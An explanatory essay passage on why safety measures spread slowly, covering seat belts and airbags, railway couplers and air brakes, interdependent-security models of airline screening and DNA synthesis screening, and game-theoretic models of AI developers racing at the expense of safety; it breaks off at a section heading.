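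American carmakers also made belts unpleasant to use. They installed separate lap and shoulder belts with two buckles, although European manufacturers already sold a self-adjusting belt that crossed both the lap and the shoulder. The American shoulder belt often kept drivers from reaching the dashboard. Executives complained in public that belts were ugly and put their cost at $23 to $34, although two senators' research suggested about $3. Waters and colleagues think the carmakers acted this way because they resented regulation.

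Regulators then tried to use the car itself to get drivers to wear belts. New cars from the 1971 model year buzzed if the driver had not fastened the belt, and most 1974 models had an interlock that kept the engine from starting until the belt was fastened. The interlock got some drivers to wear belts but infuriated many others. In October 1974 Congress took away NHTSA's power to require it and limited warning buzzers to eight seconds. Canada never required the interlock, and its provinces began passing laws requiring people to wear belts.

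### The airbag and the rule that kept changing

The American engineer John Hetrick patented an airbag for cars in 1953. In a modern airbag, a sensor detects the crash and gas fills the bag within a few hundredths of a second. Regulators called it a passive restraint because the occupant doesn't have to do anything. The automatic belt, which wrapped around the occupant when the door closed, was another passive restraint. Both appealed to regulators who had seen most drivers ignore ordinary belts, but the government took more than twenty years to settle on a rule.

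| Year | Decision |
|---|---|
| 1970 | NHTSA orders passive restraints for front seats by July 1973 and for all seats by July 1974 |
| 1972 | A federal appeals court finds the specification of the test dummy too vague, which delays the rule |
| 1976 | Transportation secretary William Coleman chooses a trial of airbag cars over a requirement |
| 1977 | His successor, Brock Adams, orders passive restraints in larger cars by 1982 and in all cars by the 1984 model year |
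| 1981 | The Reagan administration rescinds the order |
| 1983 | The Supreme Court rejects the rescission |
| 1984 | Transportation secretary Elizabeth Dole orders passive restraints in all new cars by September 1989, unless enough states require belt use |
| 1991 | Congress requires front airbags in all new cars and light trucks by the late 1990s |

NHTSA justified the 1981 rescission by citing carmakers' plans. It had expected airbags in about 60 percent of new cars, but manufacturers intended to put automatic belts in 99 percent, mostly of a kind that owners could permanently detach. The agency concluded that the rule might save few lives. Insurers sued, and in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) all nine justices found this reasoning inadequate. If detachable belts would not work, NHTSA should at least have considered requiring airbags alone. Five justices also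 held that the agency had dismissed automatic belts too quickly. Detaching an automatic belt takes effort, as fastening an ordinary one does, so laziness would make drivers more likely to stay belted. The court required NHTSA to give good reasons for abandoning a safety rule, as it would for adopting one, but did not order anyone to install airbags.

NHTSA's power to move its own deadlines may have encouraged carmakers to fight. Lee and colleagues cite Gerard and Lave, who noted that delaying the limits on exhaust fumes required an act of Congress, while NHTSA could postpone airbags itself. The industry met the exhaust limits sooner. Lee and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the difference, because carmakers and their suppliers also had to work together on the difficult task of developing a working airbag system. Mashaw and Harfst, in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and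 Deference*, conclude that letting the industry set the timetable for airbags may well have led to more deaths.

Dole's order would lapse if states with two-thirds of the population passed laws requiring belt use, so carmakers that wanted to avoid airbags began campaigning for such laws. Many states passed them, but too few met the federal conditions, and the passive-restraint requirement took effect anyway.

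### Laws that require people to wear belts

New York passed the first state belt-use law in 1984. By then parts of Australia had required belts for more than a decade, and 32 countries besides Australia and Canada had such laws. Belt use in the United States rose sharply over the following years:

| Year | Belt use |
|---|---|
| About 1970 | 25–30% |
| 1983 | 14% |
| 1994 | 58% |
| 2012 | 86.1% |
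| 2019 | 90.7% |
| 2025 | 91.3% |

The first two figures come from different kinds of survey, so they don't show that use fell in the 1970s. The 1994 figure comes from the first national survey in which observers watched a representative sample of traffic. By that year 47 states had some type of belt law, according to *The National Occupant Protection Use Survey* by Polson, Werth and Enriquez. The latest figures, from NHTSA's *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026), may slightly overstate typical use because observers collect the data in June, just after a national enforcement campaign.

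The timing is good evidence that the laws worked. Belts had been standard equipment for more than fifteen years without being widely used, and use then quadrupled in the decade when states began to require it. In the late 1960s, Canadians and Americans drove mostly the same cars and wore belts at about the same rate. Canada legislated earlier, and in the late 1990s about 90 percent of Canadians wore belts, compared with around 60 percent of Americans. Publicity and changing attitudes surely helped in both countries, so the laws don't account for the whole rise.

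Comparisons between American states are weaker evidence. In 2025, belt use was 91.9 percent in states where the police may stop a car solely because someone is unbelted, and 88.7 percent elsewhere. The margins of error overlap, and the states differ in other ways. New Hampshire, the only state without a belt law for adults, had the lowest rate in 2016, at 70.2 percent. That is far above the rates of the early 1980s, although this may be partly because residents also drive in neighbouring states that have such laws.

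As more people wore seat belts, the belts already in cars saved many more lives. Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, estimates that all vehicle safety features saved 115 lives in 1960, 27,621 in 2012, and 613,501 in total from 1960 through 2012. Belts account for 329,715 of that total, more than half, according to The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015).

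### Crash ratings and the rare risk

A law requiring seat belt use doesn't help a buyer tell which of two cars would protect its occupants better. Buyers learn little about this from experience, because deadly crashes are rare. In 1960, by Kahane's figures, 28,183 people died in cars and light trucks over 662 billion miles of driving. That is one death for every 235 vehicles, if each is driven 100,000 miles. Savage points out that nearly every trip ends safely, which strengthens people's belief that a crash won't happen to them. Most drivers also think they are safer than average.

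Crash ratings give the buyer something to see. NHTSA began publishing crash-test results in the late 1970s, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, started its own tests in 1995. The institute crashes a vehicle and rates it good, acceptable, marginal or poor. Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program*, estimate how many more people would have died if the share of vehicles rated good had never risen. For each test and year, they calculate

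lives saved = deaths × e × (g − g₀) / (1 − e × g)

Here e is the proportion by which the death rate is lower in vehicles rated good, g is the share of rated vehicles with that rating in a given year, and g₀ is that share at the start. Suppose 1,000 people die in a year, a good rating halves the death rate, and the share of vehicles rated good has risen from 10 to 90 percent. The formula gives 727 lives saved, so 1,727 people would have died if vehicles had not improved.

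The estimated total for 1999 to 2024 is 48,352 lives saved. The institute is assessing its own programme, and the calculation does not adjust for drivers' age or sex or for the weight of the vehicle. Careful people may choose well-rated cars, which would make the cars look safer than they are. The institute did find that people in lower-rated vehicles wore belts less often, and allowing for this reduced the estimate from 52,937. Some of the improvement may also be due to federal rules and ratings. The total is therefore uncertain, but the ratings do reflect real differences in safety. An earlier study that adjusted for such factors found that drivers of vehicles rated good in the side test were 70 percent less likely to die in a side crash than drivers of vehicles rated poor.

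Ratings also let a carmaker that builds a safer car prove it to customers. Much of the benefit reaches people who never looked at a rating, because the manufacturer redesigns the model for everyone. It even reaches people who refuse to wear belts, who account for about two-thirds of the lives saved that Schumacher and colleagues attribute to the frontal tests.

### What mandates added

A mandate addresses carmakers' fear of losing money on safety more directly, because every competitor has to bear the same cost. In 1956, putting five belts in every car would have cost Ford about $37.5 million, with no assurance that buyers would pay for them. After 1968, all carmakers had to install belts, so none took that risk alone.

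Features covered by federal vehicle safety standards cost Americans just over $1 trillion from 1968 to 2019, including the extra fuel needed to carry their weight (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024, *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS*). Their benefits were worth $17.3 trillion including the value people place on life and health, or $3.7 trillion counting only economic losses avoided, such as medical bills and lost work.

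The rules' contribution to this is harder to establish, because manufacturers installed some features before they had to. Simons and colleagues attribute 63 percent of the net benefits to the requirements and the rest to voluntary installation, but that split depends on assumptions about what carmakers would have done without a rule. In its announcement *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, NHTSA credits the standards with preventing more than 860,000 deaths. The announcement's dollar figures include voluntary installations, and the number of deaths prevented presumably does too.

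Mashaw and Harfst are more sceptical about the effect of mandates. They find that since the turn of the century NHTSA has mostly required equipment that manufacturers were already installing widely, some of which might have reached nearly every new car without a rule. The evidence for mandates is therefore strongest for belts and airbags, which the industry resisted for years.

### Why a new feature takes thirty years to spread

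Even a successful mandate works slowly, because it usually applies only to new cars. Canadian Underwriter's *Advances in auto safety technology take 30 years to spread* (2012) reports the IIHS's finding that a promising safety feature takes at least 30 years to reach 95 percent of vehicles on the road. Side airbags that protect the head first appeared in 1998 models, and the institute expected them to be available in 95 percent of vehicles in 2028.

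Two delays add up to those 30 years. The feature first has to spread from a few expensive models to all new ones, and then the older cars have to wear out. Suppose people replace one vehicle in fifteen each year, and every new vehicle has the feature. If owners always scrapped the oldest vehicles first, the feature would reach 95 percent of the fleet in a little over 14 years. If they scrapped vehicles at random, it would take about 43 years, because some old vehicles would survive each year's scrapping. The actual pattern falls in between, because owners scrap old cars more often than new ones, but a few keep a car for decades.

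A mandate removes most of the delay before all new vehicles have a safety feature, but not the delay while older vehicles are replaced. The institute estimated that forward collision warning would reach 95 percent of vehicles in 2049 without a mandate, and in 2034 if all new vehicles had it from 2013. That is 15 years earlier, but still 21 years after the mandate begins. Simons and colleagues likewise find that most of the benefit in any year comes from vehicles sold in earlier years.

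Belt-use laws worked faster than rules for new cars. By 1984 nearly every car on the road already had belts, so a law could change occupants' behaviour within months. The repeated postponement of the airbag rule had a lasting effect, because cars sold without airbags during the delay stayed on the road for many years.

### Did the rules override what buyers wanted?

Some people disliked these rules because they thought adults should decide such things for themselves. Belts were uncomfortable, the chance of needing one on any trip was tiny, and a person may reasonably accept a small risk to avoid a daily nuisance. Voters in Massachusetts and Nebraska repealed their states' belt laws in 1986, though both states later passed new ones.

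A rough calculation suggests that most people who went without belts in 1960 were misjudging their own interests. Suppose lap belts would have prevented only a quarter of the deaths. With one death for every 235 vehicles, belts in about 940 vehicles would have saved one life, if people wore them. At $30 per vehicle, those belts would have cost about $28,000. Fastening a belt took around two seconds, so 940 drivers making 10,000 trips each would have spent a total of about 220 days buckling up. The person saved would have gained perhaps forty years of life. The calculation leaves out discomfort, which would have to be severe to reverse the result.

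Fewer than half of the people who had chosen to buy seat belts by 1966 wore them all the time. Some of the rest presumably wanted protection but did not bother to buckle up on short trips. A law or a reminder can help such people do what they already intended.

The choice also affects other people. Children do not choose the car they ride in. In a crash, an unbelted passenger can fly into the person in front, and an unbelted driver may slide out of position and lose control. Belt use is still lower in rear seats than in front, according to NHTSA's *Occupant Restraint Use in 2025* (2026). Insurers and taxpayers pay part of the medical bills. Savage, however, rates harm to others as a limited problem in private driving and errors of judgment as a substantial one. If that is right, the main argument for belt laws is that people underestimate their own danger. Harm to others would be an even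 weaker argument if belted drivers took more risks.

The objection applies more strongly to the early airbags. NHTSA's rule required a passive restraint to protect a dummy 5 feet 9 inches tall in a frontal crash at up to 30 miles per hour. Because the rule was meant for people who ignored their belts, the bag had to inflate hard enough to stop an unbelted man. It could hit a child or a short driver sitting close to it while it was still expanding. By 2008 investigators had attributed more than 290 deaths in low-speed crashes to frontal airbags. Most of the passengers killed were children, including babies in rear-facing seats.

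GM had warned in 1979 that airbags might injure small children. Waters and colleagues note that the industry had earlier exaggerated the dangers of belts, so fewer people believed its warnings about a real danger. Frontal airbags had saved about 50,000 people by 2017, according to official estimates, far more than they killed. But most of those saved were adults, and early airbags increased the risk of death for young children in the front seat. Parents who would have declined a passenger airbag often could not buy a new car without one.

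NHTSA changed the test so that carmakers could install less forceful airbags from the 1998 model year, and allowed switches to turn off the passenger airbag in some vehicles. It later required systems that keep the airbag from inflating, or inflate it more gently, when a child is in the seat. Parents also learned to put children in the back, where the front airbag could not reach them.

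## Safeguards that depend on what others adopt: railway couplers and gene synthesis screening

An automatic coupler joins two railway cars without anyone standing between them, but it works only if both cars have one. American railways in the 1880s constantly exchanged freight cars, so a company that bought automatic couplers gained little until most other companies had bought them too. Suppliers of synthetic DNA face a similar problem when they check orders for dangerous sequences, because a customer they turn away may find another supplier that does not check.

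### Why passenger cars came first

Until the 1890s most American freight cars had link-and-pin couplers. To couple them, a trainman stood between the cars as they came together, guided an iron link into a socket and secured it with a pin. Mangled hands and missing fingers were the mark of an experienced worker, according to Linda Hall Library's *Evolution of Couplers and Brakes on 19th Century Railroads*. Braking was also dangerous because men had to turn a handwheel on each car from the top of a moving train.

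Eli Janney, a dry goods clerk in Virginia, patented a safer coupler in 1873. Its two halves locked together like hands with hooked fingers when the cars met. Invention & Technology's *The Strongest Handshake In The World* reports that the Pittsburgh, Fort Wayne and Chicago Railway tested it in 1874 and fitted it to 152 passenger cars within four years. The company kept the link and pin on its 5,000 freight cars. Its parent, the Pennsylvania Railroad, adopted the Janney coupler for passenger cars in 1876, but not for its 13,697 freight cars.

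The air brake, which George Westinghouse first patented in 1869, spread in the same uneven way. It let the engineer brake the whole train from the locomotive. In 1889, about 92 percent of passenger cars had automatic air brakes, but less than 8 percent of freight cars did, according to federal statistics cited in *Air Brakes for Freight Trains* (Usselman, 1984).

The railways knew about both devices and could obtain them. The main difference was that passenger cars rarely left their owner's lines, while a freight car might be away for months or years, according to *Changing Trains* in Invention & Technology. A typical freight train mixed cars from many companies. If one of two neighbouring cars had a link-and-pin coupler, a man still had to go between them.

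Suppose a fraction s of all freight cars have automatic couplers, and the cars mix at random. Then both cars have automatic couplers in a fraction s × s of couplings. In 1888, when less than a tenth of freight cars had safety couplers, no more than 1 percent of couplings would have been automatic. A company that fitted one more car would have made at most one in ten of that car's couplings safe. By mid-1898, 68 percent of cars had automatic couplers, so 46 percent of couplings would have been automatic. Fitting the last third of the cars therefore makes more couplings automatic than fitting the first two-thirds. Real cars did not mix perfectly, since companies kept some of their own together, so early adopters did somewhat better than these figures suggest.

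Partial adoption was less of a problem for air brakes, because a train could stop safely with only some of its cars braked. But the braked cars had to connect to the locomotive through an unbroken air pipe, so a car without the pipe cut off the air supply to every car behind it.

Railways that could avoid the problem, including several western companies such as the Union Pacific and the Northern Pacific, adopted air brakes for freight sooner. Usselman notes that common ownership helped the western companies act together. They also had mountains to cross, which made good brakes more valuable. By 1891 between 75 and 80 percent of the Northern Pacific's freight cars had air brakes, according to notes published by Stanford University.

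### Agreeing on a design

Railway companies had some reason to wait. By 1887 inventors had taken out more than 4,000 coupler patents, and a company that chose the wrong design might have had to replace it on thousands of cars. The Master Car Builders' Association, a society of the managers who bought and repaired railway cars, discussed couplers for years without choosing one. In 1886 it still thought companies should wait for a better invention, according to Scientific American's *Car Builders Perplexed About Car Couplers*.

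The association tested the leading designs and chose the Janney type as its standard in 1887. The next year the makers gave up part of their patent rights so that other manufacturers could make compatible couplers without paying for a licence. These steps removed much of the risk of choosing badly, but the standard was only a recommendation, so no company had to spend money on it.

The air brake was not ready for long freight trains until about the same time. An engineer applied it by letting air out of a pipe that ran along the train. In the association's trials near Burlington, Iowa, in 1886, the pressure dropped at the front well before the rear, so the rear cars kept rolling towards cars that were already braking. Westinghouse solved this in 1887 with a wider pipe and a valve that released air at every car. The low use of freight brakes before then was therefore partly due to a defect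 in the brakes, not simply to carelessness by the companies that declined to buy them.

### The Safety Appliance Act

The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the federal railway regulator founded in 1887, published its first accident statistics in 1889–1890. The figures showed how dangerous coupling and braking were, and Aldrich thinks they helped persuade Congress to act. *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (McDonald, 1993) reports that one in nine trainmen was injured in 1893 and one in 115 died. Lorenzo Coffin, an Iowa farmer and part-time preacher who had seen a brakeman's hand crushed, had been campaigning for a law for years.

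Railway lobbyists said re-equipping the cars would cost $25–30 million, or roughly $20 to $30 for each freight car. If each death cost the railways perhaps $200, the 310 coupling deaths of 1893 would have cost the whole industry only about $62,000.

Some states had already passed coupler laws, but their requirements conflicted and the laws had little effect. A state could hardly control the equipment on cars that arrived from other states. For these reasons, some people in the industry came to prefer a single federal rule.

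President Benjamin Harrison signed the Safety Appliance Act on March 2, 1893. Its text, U.S. Congress' *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads*, sets two deadlines. Railroads had to have handholds and a standard height for the bars that connected the cars by July 1, 1895, and automatic couplers and power brakes by January 1, 1898. McDonald's history gives both dates for the original deadline. A violation carried a $100 penalty, and a worker injured by unlawful equipment no longer lost his claim for having stayed in the job.

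The act also let a railway that had fitted enough power brakes refuse other lines' cars that lacked them. A company that delayed could therefore lose traffic as well as pay fines.

Most companies were not ready in 1898, when about a third of cars still lacked safety couplers. A depression in the mid-1890s had left many of them short of money. The ICC, which had the power to grant extensions, moved the deadline to January 1, 1900. The railways then asked for another year, complaining of delays and great expense, according to *Ask Still Further Time*, a newspaper report of the hearing. The ICC gave them seven months, according to the Monthly Catalog's entry for *Application of railroad companies for further extension of time*, so the requirement took full effect on August 1, 1900. Because of the postponements, companies that had met the original deadline had to keep coupling their cars to other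 companies' old ones for another two and a half years.

In 1903 Congress extended the law to cars and trains not previously covered and required power brakes on at least half the cars in each train. The ICC raised this share to 75 percent in 1905 and 85 percent in 1910, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Milestones in Railroad Safety*.

### Did the law save trainmen?

McDonald gives the number of trainmen killed and injured while coupling and uncoupling cars. Dividing by the number employed gives these rates:

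| Year | Trainmen | Killed | Injured | Killed per 1,000 | Injured per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 179,636 | 310 | 8,753 | 1.73 | 48.7 |
| 1894 | 160,033 | 181 | 5,539 | 1.13 | 34.6 |
| 1898 | 170,708 | 182 | 5,290 | 1.07 | 31.0 |
| 1901 | 209,043 | 163 | 2,377 | 0.78 | 11.4 |
| 1904 | 253,834 | 269 | 3,506 | 1.06 | 13.8 |
| 1908 | 281,645 | 198 | 3,116 | 0.70 | 11.1 |

Between 1893 and 1908 the death rate fell by 59 percent and the injury rate by 77 percent, but a comparison that starts in 1893 overstates the law's effect. More than half of the fall in the death rate came in 1894, when the coupler deadline was still more than three years away, and railways could not have refitted a million cars in a year. The depression is a more likely cause of that early drop, since it left less freight to move and fewer inexperienced new men on the job.

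Better reporting probably hid some of the improvement, as the *Railway Age Gazette*, a trade journal, suggested in 1910. Federal law began to require accident reports in 1901, which may help explain why recorded deaths rose from 141 in 1902 to 269 in 1904.

The fall in injuries between 1899 and 1901, from 28.3 to 11.4 per thousand, is better evidence that the equipment worked, because it came as the last companies fitted their cars and after the depression had ended. In Aldrich's figures, deaths from coupling fell from 1.20 per thousand trainmen in 1895 to 0.78 in 1901, and deaths from falling off cars or hitting overhead obstructions, which air brakes helped prevent, fell from 2.44 to 2.03. Subtracting both from the total shows that deaths from all other causes rose from 2.81 to 4.54, so railway work was not becoming safer in general. British trainmen's coupling deaths fell by only about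 a tenth over those six years, while the American rate fell by a third.

It is harder to say how much of this improvement required a law. Aldrich notes that railways had begun installing the equipment in 1888, partly because it raised productivity, and they might eventually have finished without Congress. But the economic historian Albert Fishlow found that air brakes raised productivity much less than innovations such as steel rails. Usselman adds that managers did not really know how much the brakes would earn them. The law probably mattered most for the companies that would otherwise have fitted their cars last, and most of the benefit depended on those companies.

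### Two stable outcomes

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) models this kind of problem mathematically. Its main example is airlines that screen luggage for bombs. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags is still in danger from bags transferred from other airlines. In 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland. The bomb was in a bag checked in at Malta and transferred at Frankfurt and London, and nobody inspected the bag at either transfer.

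Suppose there are two airlines, and a bomb would cost either of them 1,000. An airline that does not screen has a 20 percent chance of losing a plane to one of its own bags. It also has a 10 percent chance of passing a bomb to the other airline. Screening costs 185 and removes both dangers. (The probabilities are absurdly high to keep the numbers simple.) The table shows each airline's expected cost, including screening:

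| | B screens | B does not screen |
|---|---|---|
| **A screens** | A: 185, B: 185 | A: 285, B: 200 |
| **A does not screen** | A: 200, B: 285 | A: 280, B: 280 |

If B screens, A should too, because its cost is 185 with screening and 200 without. If B does not screen, A should not either, because its cost is 285 with screening and 280 without. Both outcomes are therefore stable, meaning neither airline can gain by changing its decision alone. But each airline's cost is 95 lower when both screen than when neither does.

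B's choice matters to A because a plane can be destroyed only once. Screening normally saves A 20 percent of 1,000, or 200. If B does not screen, then in a tenth of the cases where A's screening stops a bomb, one from B would destroy the plane anyway. That reduces the saving to 180, which is less than the price. With p as the chance of a loss from the airline's own bags, q as the chance of one from the other airline, L as the loss and c as the cost of screening, there are two stable outcomes when

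p × L × (1 − q) < c < p × L

In the example, each airline's decision depends on the other's only if the cost of screening, c, is between 180 and 200. If screening cost less than 180, both airlines would do it regardless. If it cost between 200 and 280, neither would screen even if the other did, although both would be better off if both were required to.

When screening costs 185, A will screen if B makes a believable promise to do the same, and B then has no reason to break it. A fine of slightly more than 5 would also work, and neither airline would ever have to pay it. When screening costs 250, B would gain by breaking its promise, so somebody has to enforce the agreement.

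In this example, the other airline's failure to screen bags makes screening 10 percent less valuable, whereas in 1888 other companies' old couplers made a new one at least 90 percent less valuable. Railways could therefore get stuck with old couplers over a wider range of costs. Computer networks can be nearly as bad, because one infected machine can infect all the others. With ten computers and the same probabilities, Kunreuther and Heal's formula implies that protection is worth only about 77 to an owner if nobody else has it, compared with 200 if everyone does.

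### Tipping the rest

When there are two stable outcomes, changing the behaviour of a few firms can be enough to change everyone's. In a second paper titled *Interdependent Security*, Heal and Kunreuther (2004) give an example with three airlines. Screening would cost 85 each for Airlines 1 and 2, and 200 for Airline 3, which is much more likely to pass on a bomb.

Screening costs airline 1 and airline 2 85 each, but when nobody screens it is worth only 63 to either of them, so neither buys it. If a regulator makes airline 3 screen, the value to each of the others rises to 90, and both start screening voluntarily. Expected costs fall from 433 to 85 for each of the first two airlines, and from 352 to 200 for the third. Airline 3 would not have started on its own, because screening costs it 200 and saves it at most that much. The other two would gain enough to profitably pay it to start.

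Under the model's assumptions, the cheapest way to tip an industry into adopting a safeguard is to persuade the firms that create the most danger for others, even if they are expensive to persuade. A trade association can have a similar effect by having its members refuse bags from airlines that do not screen. The Safety Appliance Act similarly let railways refuse cars without power brakes.

There is little sign that adoption by a few railways could have tipped the rest into following. The Northern Pacific had fitted most of its freight cars with air brakes by 1891, but many other companies were still asking for more time at the end of the decade. The model also assumes that firms know the risks and respond to them exactly, while railway managers were unsure what the equipment was worth. Nor does tipping work for every safeguard. If other people's vaccinations make an infection rarer, each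 remaining person has less reason to get vaccinated.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists can order DNA by sending a company the sequence they want. This saves laboratories a lot of work, but someone could also use it to obtain part of a dangerous virus or the gene for a toxin. Many suppliers therefore compare each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If they find a match, they look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill it. In 2009 leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a common screening protocol, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*.

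A supplier that does not screen weakens the screening others do, because customers they refuse can buy from it instead. Screening by the other suppliers can still stop careless orders and make a malicious buyer's search longer and riskier, so ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* somewhat overstates the problem when it argues that a single lax supplier can defeat the system for everyone. But partial screening probably protects against a determined buyer much less than the share of suppliers that screen would suggest.

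The incentives are worse than in the airline example. An airline that screens protects its own planes, while most of the harm from a released pathogen would fall on people with no connection to the supplier. Screening also costs money, delays orders and sometimes loses a sale. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, an executive of a company that screens, warns that providers who skip screening may win the order. If so, a supplier could still profit from not screening after all its competitors had started, and full coverage would not sustain itself. This is closer to the case where the airlines' screening costs 250 and promises are not enough.

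Many suppliers therefore want the law to require screening. They would benefit commercially because cheaper rivals would face the same costs, but that does not make them wrong about the incentives. In June 2026, researchers, national security experts and former White House officials signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, published by GEN as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also supported it because AI could make dangerous sequences easier to design.

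The share of suppliers that screen is uncertain. ChinaTalk reports that many of the major companies screen voluntarily but some providers do not, and that about 34 percent of the world's providers are in China. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) aim for more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, which suggests that they think the current share is lower. They also want 90 percent of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests, because a supplier can screen orders and still miss dangerous sequences.

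### What governments require

The United States issued voluntary guidance on gene synthesis screening in 2010. In April 2024, a federal framework required federally funded life sciences researchers to buy from suppliers that screen, but an executive order in May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace it, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The replacement was due within months but took a year and a half.

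The White House published the new policy on November 5, 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that researchers with federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must verify its customers and screen orders above a short minimum length with a tool tested by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It must also report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must run only jobs that an approved screening tool has authorised. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against the whole institution.

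The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It does not cover companies, private laboratories or individuals who receive no federal money. It also leaves older benchtop machines in use, although it encourages manufacturers to buy them back (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). NIST has a lot to do in a short time, with no guarantee of enough funding.

British and European rules are less advanced. Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would require suppliers to screen, but it will not be binding until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks American requirements could spread screening abroad anyway, because foreign suppliers want to sell to American customers.

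A supplier that sells to both federally funded and private laboratories must set up screening for the first group and may find it simplest to screen everyone. A supplier with only private customers gains nothing by screening, and may attract buyers who want lower prices or faster delivery if it doesn't. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to close this gap by requiring every supplier that sells in the United States to screen. Members of both parties have introduced screening bills in the Senate and the House, but neither had become law by mid-November 2026.

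## Competition that penalises caution

A DNA supplier that screens its orders may lose some customers to a faster rival. A careful firm may lose much more in a race, a competition in which finishing first is worth so much that each competitor gains by giving up some safety for speed. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development so that safety research could catch up. The heads of several competing companies soon agreed (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*). Any of these companies could slow down on its own, but each may expect a rival to press ahead. Economists and philosophers have modelled when that fear would lead to disaster.

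### A race to build the first powerful AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

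The number μ sets how much skill matters compared with dropping precautions. If μ is 10, skill can add up to 10 points to a team's score, while dropping every precaution adds 1. If μ is 0.1, dropping precautions matters far more than skill.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, teams don't care who wins, and when it is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for them as a disaster.

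In the simplest version nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. All teams therefore choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team then lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team, so it gains ε × *s* × *e*/μ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case its AI is now less likely to work. That costs it ε/*n*. Teams keep cutting safety while the gain is larger than the cost, and they stop when the two are equal:

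s × e / μ = 1 / n, which gives s = μ / (e × n)

Teams take full precautions (the maximum safety level of 1) if μ is at least *e* × *n*. Otherwise, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*e* × *n*).

Take two teams with μ and *e* both equal to 1, and suppose both start at a safety level of 0.8. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning from 50 to 51 percent, which is worth 0.008. The cut costs it 0.005, so it goes ahead, and its rival does the same. At 0.5 the gain has shrunk to 0.005 and neither team wants to cut further. The table gives the result for other cases with μ equal to 1:

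| Teams | Enmity | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous. Each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, but it still gets the same advantage from a small cut in safety.

Racing also leaves the teams worse off by their own standards. With two teams and an enmity of 1, each could expect a payoff of 0.5 if both took full precautions, but gets only 0.25 by racing. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds a more extreme result for firms competing to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at virtually any intellectual task. In the model, once the market exceeds a certain size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative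 expected value for them.

### When knowing more makes things worse

One might expect teams to behave more sensibly if they knew how strong they and their rivals were. In this model they behave worse. The table shows the chance of disaster with two teams and μ equal to 1, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas:

| What each team knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
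| Only its own | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% |

When each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take fewer precautions because they have little chance of winning otherwise. With two teams and an enmity of 1, each team chooses a safety level of half its capability, so even the strongest possible team goes no higher than 0.5. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level depends on its lead, because it takes precautions only up to the point where the second team would find it worthwhile to overtake by being reckless. With an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level equals its lead. The average gap between two random capabilities is one third, so the average safety level is also one third.

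Secrecy is not always safer, however. In the right-hand column, publishing everyone's capability lowers the risk from 56 to 42 percent compared with each team knowing only its own. With less enmity, a team with a lead of 0.5 can take full precautions without fear of being overtaken. Teams that know no one's capability, including their own, are still the safest, but real companies test their models and can hardly avoid learning how good they are. According to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), later work by Emery-Xu and colleagues found that revealing capabilities usually reduces risk, except in a very hostile race that a team can almost certainly win by cutting corners.

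In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team also chooses its safety level only once, so it cannot watch its rivals and slow down when they do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can change speed at any time, and secrecy is harmful because a firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. This makes it more tempting to break a mutual slowdown.

### Three labs and a shared hazard

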